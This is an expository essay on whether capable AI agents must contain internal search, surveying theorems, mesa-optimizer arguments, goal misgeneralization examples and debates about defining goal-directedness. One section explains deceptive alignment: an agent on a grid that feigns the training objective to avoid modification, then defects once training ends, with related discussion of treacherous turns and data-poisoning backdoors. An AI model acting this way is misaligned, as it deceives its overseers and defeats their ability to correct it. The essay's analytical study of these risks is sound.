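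Here the agent's value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, the wrong action is worse than the right one by at least $\Delta$, and any near-optimal agent reaches the cell with probability at least $\rho$. The factor $\gamma^{t_i}$ reduces the weight of later rewards. If $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are both 0.1, the distance is at least 0.8. Somebody who saw only the agent's memory could then guess with at least 90 per cent accuracy which of two equally likely trays the agent was on.

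This constrains an agent's internals only slightly. In the example, one bit of memory is enough if it selects between two tables with 24 entries each. A second theorem shows that the memory contains an approximate model of the environment if the values of many goals that depend only on the next state can already be predicted from it. These values are averages over the transition probabilities, so the assumption is close to the conclusion.

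*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires an agent to do well only on average over a set of tests. In each test, the agent bets on whether a sequence of actions will lead to a particular observation. If the true probability is 0.8, the best bet wins 80 per cent of the time. An agent that makes the wrong bet with probability $w$ wins with probability $0.8 - 0.6w$, so its shortfall is $0.75w$ as a proportion of the best rate. If this shortfall averages 3 per cent over many such tests, the agent makes the wrong bet in only 4 per cent of cases.

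Bets of this kind don't reveal a full model, because an agent that believes an event is 60 per cent likely bets the same way as one that believes it is 90 per cent likely. To recover the actual probability, Nayebi lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with different chances of winning. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and perfect choices, the average squared error is at most 0.0025, so the estimate is typically within about 0.05 of the true value.

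Nayebi similarly proves that low average regret limits how often an agent's memory can confuse two histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite bets. An agent that can't tell them apart will lose one of the bets more often than necessary, which raises its regret. Nayebi emphasizes that the structure an agent must have depends on the tests, because no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish situations that its goals never test.

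One of Nayebi's corollaries seems closer to Wentworth's conjecture, since it derives "informational modularity" from tests that come in separate blocks. It proves that memory must preserve the distinctions needed for each block, but not that memory stores them in separate parts or that a separate part searches for plans.

### Policies that outgrow every table

None of these theorems rules out lookup tables. A result on growing environments does, but it requires infinitely many situations. In that result, a policy's score is the sum of its chances of success over all pairs of starting state and goal, and its robustness is defined by how fast this score grows as the environments get larger.

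A finite table needs a *default* action for every input that it doesn't list. Its entries can involve only finitely many combinations of start and goal. In all the others, it behaves exactly like a *default policy*, which takes the same action every time. So

$$\text{score of the table} \le \text{score of its default policy} + C,$$

where the constant $C$ doesn't grow with the environments.

For example, suppose we test three policies on square boards with odd side lengths from 5 to 101 cells. The boards have no inner walls, and the goal is always the centre. The first policy always moves up. The second uses controller B's table on the five-by-five board and moves up on all others. The third is controller E, which follows four fixed rules.

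| Policy | Successful starts out of 176,792 |
|---|---|
| Always up | 1,274 |
| B's table, with "up" as the default | 1,296 |
| Controller E | 176,792 |

As we add larger boards, B's table will stay exactly 22 starts ahead of the policy that always moves up, while E's lead over both will keep growing.

A policy whose score grows faster than that of every default policy therefore can't be a table. The theorem also assumes that the policy is a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The automaton reads the goal and the history so far symbol by symbol, and its final state determines the action.

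If only one action had infinitely many inputs leading to it, the policy would be a table with that action as its default. A policy that no default policy can match must therefore have at least two such actions. An automaton with finitely many states can handle infinitely many inputs only by returning to a state it has already visited, so it must contain a cycle on the way to each of these actions. These *classifying cycles* count as distinct because they lead to different actions, even if they lie on the same loop. For instance, a two-state machine could switch states with each symbol it reads, taking one action after inputs of even length and another after inputs of odd length.

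An automaton can have classifying cycles without searching. If the input begins with the direction of the goal, an automaton for E can immediately enter one of four states and stay there while it reads the rest. Each of these states loops back to itself, so the automaton has four classifying cycles. It compares no plans, and its cycles only let it treat infinitely many inputs the same way.

The paper that proves the theorem interprets the cycles as a sign that a robust policy uses some pattern shared by many inputs, but says this is far from what would make a policy an agent. It suggests extending the result to more powerful machines, or adding assumptions about the environment that might force a policy to contain a world model or a search. Testing can't confirm that a policy meets the theorem's condition, because a large enough lookup table can match any policy on finitely many boards.

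### Reasons to expect search anyway

One of Wentworth's readers argued informally for the conjecture. To control something far away, a system has to predict and counteract everything that might interfere on the way, which requires a world model. Many disturbances will be new, so the system also needs a way to work out responses to them. For example, a thermostat's simple rule can handle ordinary weather, but not a hostile civilization trying to cool the room.

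This argument is strong against fixed responses but weaker as support for search in particular. Even against a new disturbance, search is limited by the model and estimates it uses. KataGo's search ran normally during the ring attacks, but its network evaluated the positions wrongly. More search still made KataGo harder to beat, which fits the idea that search helps when stored judgements are wrong.

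Wentworth gives a different reason, which is that a search procedure can use itself to solve smaller problems. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner can first use the same method to find a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento. A network with limited capacity could therefore store one general procedure instead of many separate responses. This works best if the tasks break down into similar problems and the network's design makes it easy to reuse a procedure.

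An example from Alex Flint suggests that speed may also favour search. A central computer sends out robots that follow simple rules. Each day, it builds more of the kinds that collected the most of some resource the day before. The robots improve slowly, and it is hard to locate the world model or the planning in this system. The computer could improve them faster by learning to predict from the robots' videos how well a set of rules will do, then searching for rules with high predicted scores. This faster version has an obvious world model and search, but Flint suspects that it is only one of several ways to turn information into action.

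Flint also described an agent with no clear boundary between modelling and planning. Starting from some plan, it samples several possible world models and scores each by how well it fits the evidence. It then improves the plan slightly for every model, giving more weight to those that fit better, and repeats with new samples. It never stores a single picture of the world, but Flint argues that it should eventually arrive at the same plan as an agent that builds a model first. This is a good objection to requiring separate parts for modelling and planning, but the agent still succeeds by search, because it improves its plans using an explicit score. It also generally needs more computation, so a theorem that assumed efficiency might exclude it.

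Some of Flint's other proposed counterexamples involve no search. One is a virus that spreads through a large population and makes everybody cough. Another reader, Adam Jermyn, replied that the virus doesn't do this robustly, since immune systems adapt and people invent vaccines. If the virus evolves in response, the case becomes more like natural selection, which Jermyn found the most confusing example. Natural selection arguably has a world model, in the form of DNA adapted to its surroundings, but its "planning" extends only to the next generation.

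### Whether heuristics could do as well

A collection of simple rules might also generalize widely if the system can combine them in new ways. Readers of *LLMs as Giant Lookup Tables of Shallow Circuits*, the early-2026 proposal about language models, pointed out that people rely on heuristics too. In one reader's example, experienced firefighters often act on patterns that worked before, without consciously deciding what to do.

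Another reader of the proposal suggested why training might favour such rules. Evolution keeps random mutations that help over a whole lifetime, so a very general ability gains an advantage every time the animal uses it. Gradient descent instead adjusts each weight to reduce the error on individual training examples, which may favour rules suited to those examples. A third reader objected that evolution has mostly produced narrow abilities, with humans and other clever animals as exceptions.

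The argument from gradient descent is speculative, and its author called it unpolished. Training averages the adjustments from many examples, so it should also strengthen a general procedure that helps with all of them. But training can improve such a procedure only if its early, incomplete versions already reduce the error. A half-built search may help little, whereas a new rule for one kind of situation can help immediately. Composed heuristics therefore have a plausible advantage early in training, but the argument doesn't show that they keep it as the tasks become more varied.

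The choice between search and learned responses may not be sharp, since one system can combine them, as AlphaGo does. As tasks become more diverse, a model might rely more on search while keeping its learned responses.

### Arguments from computational hardness

Another argument for search is based on how much computation some problems require. In *3-SAT*, the task is to set yes-or-no variables so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Forty variables have about 1.1 trillion possible settings. Many planning problems can encode 3-SAT. If solving it takes a very long computation, no short, fixed set of rules can reliably solve all those planning problems. A successful system would have to do a lot of computation after receiving each problem, and search is the most familiar way to do it.

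Under the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof, which Lance Fortnow described that month in "The Exponential Time Refutation". Anthropic published its own refutation the same month in "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT". The title means that the exponent in the running time grows more slowly than the number of variables, $n$. Arguments that planners need exponential time can no longer rely on the hypothesis.

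A weaker version of the argument could rely on the unproven conjecture that P and NP are different. If the conjecture is true, the time needed for 3-SAT grows faster than any fixed power of $n$, so no program with polynomial running time can solve every case.

Neither version shows that a successful system must search. Hardness results concern worst cases, and an agent may meet only easier ones or manage with approximate answers. These results also limit how quickly a program can finish but don't dictate which steps it takes, so a long computation doesn't have to involve comparing candidates.

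Wentworth would not accept a disproof of the agent-structure conjecture that relies on *Rice's theorem* and models agents and environments as arbitrary programs. The theorem states that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, which someone might use to argue that behaviour can't reveal structure. Wentworth's objection is that real agents and environments are not arbitrary programs. In the physical world, for example, influences travel at a limited speed and the same laws hold everywhere, and a theorem about agents could use these regularities.

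## Which definition the argument about mesa-optimizers needs

No theorem yet allows anyone to infer search from success, so an argument about mesa-optimizers can't treat the two definitions of optimization as interchangeable. We can write the argument as four premises:

1. Training can produce a model that optimizes.
2. The model's objective can differ from the training objective even though the model scores well in training.
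3. In situations unlike those in training, the model competently pursues its own objective.
4. Competent pursuit of a wrong objective can do great harm.

### What each premise requires

The claim that training can produce a model that optimizes is nearly trivial under the outcome-based definition. Langosco and colleagues' coin agent qualifies, because it got past the obstacles to the end of level after level. Under the search-based definition, the claim is about a mechanism, and the coin agent's behaviour is hardly evidence for it. The premise then requires training to produce the search without a designer's help, so TreeQN, whose designers built the search in, shows only that networks that search can exist.

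Whether the objectives can differ depends on what "the model's objective" refers to. Hubinger and colleagues mean the criterion used in the model's internal search. In one of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A model that searches for ways to press the button and a model that searches for ways to get light will both press it as often as they can. The delay before the reward shows that the reward comes from the lamp, but training selects models by their actions, which are the same. The two models therefore have different objectives even while they behave identically in training.

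Under the outcome-based definition, if the two models act identically in training, they can differ only in what they would do in other situations, for instance after somebody rewires the lamp to a switch. The premise that their objectives differ then adds nothing to the premise about new situations, so the argument has three steps instead of four.

Some ways objectives can differ also require a particular internal structure. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence, and which wrongly believes that it destroys the dirt it removes. It cleans well because of this mistake, and would stop if it learned the truth. This description requires the robot's objective to be separate from its beliefs, but doesn't require the robot to compare plans.

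Search supports the argument most in the premise about competence. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer to keep pursuing its objective in new situations because it computes its behaviour from that objective. This reason is good but incomplete. Controller F computed every move from its goal but never reached it, because its model of its own wheels was wrong.

Search isn't necessary either. Suppose the designers wanted the marker to reach a red flag, which always stood on the centre cell during training, and then they moved the flag to the top left corner. A version of A that had learned to aim for the middle of the board would take the marker to the middle from all 24 starts, and so would B. On a seven-by-seven board, A would still reach the middle from all 48 starts, but B would reach it from only 3 if it moved up by default. E would also reach it from all 48 if its four rules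 aimed for the middle, even though E doesn't search. The wrong objective carries over to the larger board because A and E each combine a goal with a general way of reaching it, and search is only one such way.

The premise about harm concerns only outcomes. Demski, who had earlier distinguished selection from control, argues in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* that a system that searches and one that doesn't are equally concerning if they are equally effective. If systems without search turn out to be less dangerous, they are an easier case of the same problem. Demski calls any policy that effectively steers towards an objective a *mesa-controller*, whether or not it searches.

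Richard Ngo objected that this covers every highly competent policy. Demski then proposed excluding policies that are totally *myopic*, but was unsure how to define the term. An example is a question-answering system whose goal is limited to its current answer, so it doesn't steer the world toward any outcome.

Search may still affect how likely the harm is. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model that optimizes without its programmers' knowledge might take extreme actions far outside its intended role. A search through many options seems more likely to produce such actions than rules learned from familiar cases.

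### Where the argument can equivocate

A capable model's reliable success at difficult tasks doesn't by itself show that the model will pursue a stored objective wherever people use it. Calling the model an optimizer can hide this gap, because the word can mean either that a system reliably succeeds or that it searches internally, choosing its actions by an objective stored inside it. To get from the first meaning to the second, the argument needs a further premise connecting reliable success to internal search. The theorems about world models don't provide that premise, because a policy can encode a world model without planning.

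A network can competently pursue a wrong goal without internal search, as B and E show. Researchers would therefore make the opposite mistake, and be falsely reassured, if they found no search in a network and concluded that it isn't an optimizer and so can't competently pursue a wrong goal.

Another assumption is that solving inner alignment will also make the behaviour acceptable. *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* attributes this assumption to Hubinger, who makes it because he thinks the most important catastrophic failures come from wrong objectives. The essay separates inner alignment from *objective robustness*, in which the behavioural objective matches the training objective and continues to do so in new situations. Hubinger may be right about catastrophes, but his assumption leaves out failures caused by a wrong model of the world, like F's.

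An argument that uses one definition throughout avoids the equivocation, but either definition leaves something to prove. If the argument defines optimization by internal search, it can explain why a wrong objective would persist in new situations, but it has to show that training produces search and that search leads to coherent objectives, which Hubinger and colleagues only assume. If it defines optimization by outcomes, experiments have already demonstrated small cases of the first three premises. But each experiment covers only the situations that somebody tried, so the argument needs another reason to expect the same wrong goal elsewhere.

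### Restating the risk by outcomes

*Goal Misgeneralization* explicitly drops the structural assumptions of the 2019 paper, so its definition doesn't require a model to represent a goal or have desires. It calls a model *capable* of a task in some setting if a little tuning would make it perform the task well there. The model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of the intended task, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal instead.

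One example is an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it learned to follow an expert bot that showed the way. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always chose a wrong order. The agent skilfully followed this bot past the obstacles and kept collecting negative reward, although it could observe the reward. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it merely got stuck, so they didn't count this failure as goal misgeneralization.

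An agent can also create the unfamiliar situation through its own actions. One agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. While it was unskilled, chopping faster always earned it more reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

The definition works less well when the supposed goal is little more than a pattern of behavior. The researchers gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which it asked for the values of two unknown letters before evaluating an expression. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher asked what 6 was before it answered 8. The researchers describe its goal as asking the user at least one question. One could equally say that it copied the pattern of the examples, and the definition gives no reason to prefer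 the first description.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes goal misgeneralization as learning a goal that turns out to be wrong when the model is used. The phrase "learning a goal" suggests that the goal is inside the model, but what happens in use determines whether the goal counts as wrong.

Knowing something about a system's internals still helps in choosing a remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the outcomes of actions and one that scores those outcomes. If the predictions are bad, improving them will make the policy more competent. If the scores are biased, better predictions may do more harm, because the policy will plan more competently for the wrong thing. Likewise, repairing F's wheels is an improvement only if its stored goal is right. The paper's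 concern extends beyond planners, since its "internally-represented goals" include implicit representations that play a similar role in policies without a separate scoring part.

Recent introductions to AI risk often define agency by behaviour. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) describe it as consistently steering outcomes towards specific targets despite obstacles. A chess program has agency in this sense if it reliably moves towards checkmate whatever its opponent does. Grey and Segerie see no need to assume that it wants to win. They think agency isn't dangerous by itself but becomes dangerous when combined with other capabilities. For example, a system that also knows about its own situation can behave differently when somebody is evaluating it.

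Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use "want" in a similar way in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 3*, says that an AI "wants" something if it behaves as though it does. Such an AI reliably steers towards certain outcomes, anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change, whether or not it has feelings. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a response to the book, accepts that a crafty AI set on destroying humanity could do so, but asks whether we should reason about AI as though it had preferences at all.

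If "wants" is only shorthand for reliably steering toward an outcome, the fact that computers have no desires is not an objection to using it. The question in *Computers Don't Want* becomes important when someone uses the shorthand to predict what an AI will do in conditions nobody has observed. That prediction assumes that whatever produced the steering so far will keep steering toward the same outcome, which is a claim about the mechanism.

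### Deceptive alignment

Hubinger and colleagues call a model *deceptively aligned* if it has a wrong objective but temporarily pursues the training objective to avoid being modified. In their example, an agent starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid. Training rewards reaching the top left corner, but the agent's own objective is to reach the top right corner in as many runs as possible. There are five runs, and training can change the agent only after each of the first two. If the agent goes to the top right corner in either of those, training replaces its objective, and it will have reached that corner only once. If it goes to the top left corner in both, it can go to the top right corner in the remaining three.

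Waiting helps the agent only because more than one run follows training. With one later run, the agent would reach its corner once whether or not it waited, and with none it would do better to go there immediately.

Deceptive alignment requires three conditions. The model's objective must extend beyond the next change to its weights. The model must also represent that something is selecting it for a particular objective and, at least roughly, what that objective is, though it needn't represent how the training algorithm works or even that there is one. Finally, it must predict that the threat of modification will end.

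None of these conditions mentions search, but they all require the model to represent something about its future or its training. They also rely on the distinction between a model whose aim has become the training objective and one that has learned what that objective is, as a fact about its surroundings, but kept its old aim. Both models score well, so their behaviour in training can't reveal which is which. Hubinger and colleagues add that once a model cooperates fully, its own objective no longer affects its outputs, so training has little influence on that objective and may leave it fixed.

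A table could show the same behaviour, with one entry for going to the top left corner during training and another for going to the top right corner afterwards. But training never scores the second entry, so it doesn't favour that entry over a harmless one. Someone could still install the entry on purpose, as attackers do when they tamper with training data to give a network a hidden response to a special input. A planner needs no such entry, because it can use its objective and its knowledge of training to work out when to switch.

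In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Demski wrote that a controller without internal search might be severely misaligned, "but not through explicitly planned treacherous turns". In a *treacherous turn*, a system that seemed aligned acts otherwise once it has a good opportunity. Demski added that nobody understood mesa-optimizers well enough to be confident of this claim.

*Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* suggests that a system without search could deceive too. Such a system might store what it knows about its goal separately from what it knows about the world, then combine the two directly, like the one-step solver for quadratics. Learning more about the world, including its training, could then raise its training score while its goal stayed wrong. On the three-by-three grid, the rule "cooperate during training if at least two runs will follow" is enough for deception. A system that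 derived this rule from its goal would betray its designers at the right time without comparing candidate plans.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats goal misgeneralization and mesa-optimization as separate routes to a harmful goal, and claims that only a goal produced by mesa-optimization may be concealed by design. This claim fits deceptive alignment, but the concealment depends on what the model knows about its training and how it uses that knowledge, because a mesa-optimizer that knows nothing about its training has no reason to hide anything.

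### Behaviour or structure

Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher, argued that goal-directedness should be defined by behaviour, although deceptive models seem to be a strong case for defining it by what is inside a system. He reasoned that people want to know whether an AI is goal-directed so that they can predict how safe it will be and how well it will perform, and that both depend only on its behaviour. Two systems that would behave identically in every possible situation must therefore be equally goal-directed, even if one of them is a giant lookup table. Shimi accepted looking inside a system as a practical way to find out what it would do, but not as part of the definition.

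Ngo replied with an analogy to anger. We want to know whether people are angry partly because it helps us predict whether they are safe to be near. But two equally angry people may not be equally dangerous, since one may be tired and go to bed instead of starting a fight. Defining anger by behaviour would also work badly for people who only pretend to be angry, and would leave out an angry person's fantasies about hitting somebody. Shimi answered that if someone would act exactly the same way whether angry or only pretending, the difference doesn't matter for predicting whether they will punch someone.

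This answer relies on knowing behaviour in all situations, which nobody does. Ngo compared it to telling a rocket engineer that a good concept of length must still work at the speed of light. In practice we observe behaviour in a few situations and guess the rest, and knowing the mechanism helps us guess. For example, AlphaGo's networks can play well without the tree search. Someone watching ordinary games might not notice that the search was missing, but knowing this would help them predict play in unfamiliar positions.

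Another reader pointed out that even if danger depends only on behaviour, goal-directedness may be one of the causes of that behaviour, so it needn't be defined by that behaviour. Shimi accepted this criticism of the argument but did not accept the structural view.

Shimi also faced the problem that any behaviour fits some goal, if only a trivial one, and proposed discounting goals by how trivial they are and adopting Dennett's intentional stance. But two equally demanding goals may fit the behaviour equally well, and Shimi had no rule for choosing between them.

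Shimi later took the more moderate position, in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, that checking whether a system is goal-directed will probably require knowing its structure, but that researchers first need to know which range of behaviours to check for. A reader asked how this applied to a deceptive system, which could temporarily behave in any way. Shimi replied that such a system must eventually act on its goal to achieve it.

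That defends the definition but doesn't help anyone who has to decide whether to switch the system on. This is why Filan wanted a definition that refers to the algorithm. The two sides are partly answering different questions. Shimi's account is a reasonable answer to what makes a system worrying, while Filan's requirement concerns how to recognise such a system in time.

Even people who define optimization by internal structure disagree about which structure matters. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* considers an explicitly represented goal, with or without search. If a system has no such goal, one harmful habit is little reason to expect others that serve the same end. One reader disagreed, because a single value can be spread over many interlocking heuristics that together have nearly the same effect. People spread a value out this way when they want to benefit from acting on it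 without appearing to hold it.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that neither approach measures an objective property. In their view, a score for goal-directedness measures only how well a formal model fits a system. If a mouse will end up in a black hole whichever way it turns, whether it counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how the researcher models its choices. Looking inside the mouse wouldn't settle every case either. A mouse may reliably find cheese while being aware only of looking for something yellow, so what it is looking for depends partly on its surroundings.

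Rajcic and Søgaard suggest placing AI systems in realistic simulations and observing their behaviour, without deciding what goals the systems have. This would be enough to assess the premise about harm, because people can recognise a disaster without agreeing on the goal behind it. It would be less useful for assessing the premise that a model's objective differs from the training objective, which Rajcic and Søgaard think is true only relative to some way of modelling the system. Simulations also can't rule out deception if the model can distinguish them from real use. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness may still be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

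### Goal-models instead of utility functions

Most writers in this debate treat an internal goal as a function that scores outcomes. In *On Goal-Models* (February 2026), Ngo instead proposed thinking of it as a *goal-model*, which is like a world model except that it represents how an agent wants the world to be.

Ngo describes utility functions as "global but shallow", because they give every possible world a number but usually depend on a few simple features. Ngo calls goal-models "local but deep". For example, an architect may have a detailed idea of how the parts of a cathedral should fit together, but be unable to say how much worse one flawed cathedral is than another, or which gambles between them to accept. The architect can still work towards the ideal, as a guided rocket corrects its course without calculating how bad each possible miss would be.

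This works best near the goal. Ngo's example is a school student who wants to run a large company but is too far from that goal to steer towards it, so the student must first choose among plans. Ngo suggests that an outer control process guides such choices, as people pick goals and plans that fit their idea of who they are. One reader objected that choosing a career is already control in Demski's sense, because the student can follow only one path.

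Another reader pointed to *decision transformers* as a working example of goals without a utility function. Such a system learns to predict recorded games. To play, it predicts the next action of a player who will eventually win. It plays fairly well, but it doesn't reliably choose the action most likely to lead to a win, because its choice depends on its predictions of how the game will continue. It may pass over a strong move if most recorded players would have botched the follow-up. According to the reader, fully correcting this amounts to searching the tree of possible futures.

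Ngo calls the idea inchoate and admits to not knowing exactly what a world model is, so the idea can't yet replace the search-based definition. It would still change what researchers look for, since a model could have a detailed wrong goal without any function that scores every outcome. On this view, competent pursuit of a goal might also be less likely in very unfamiliar situations, where a goal-model may give no direction but a utility function would still rank the options.
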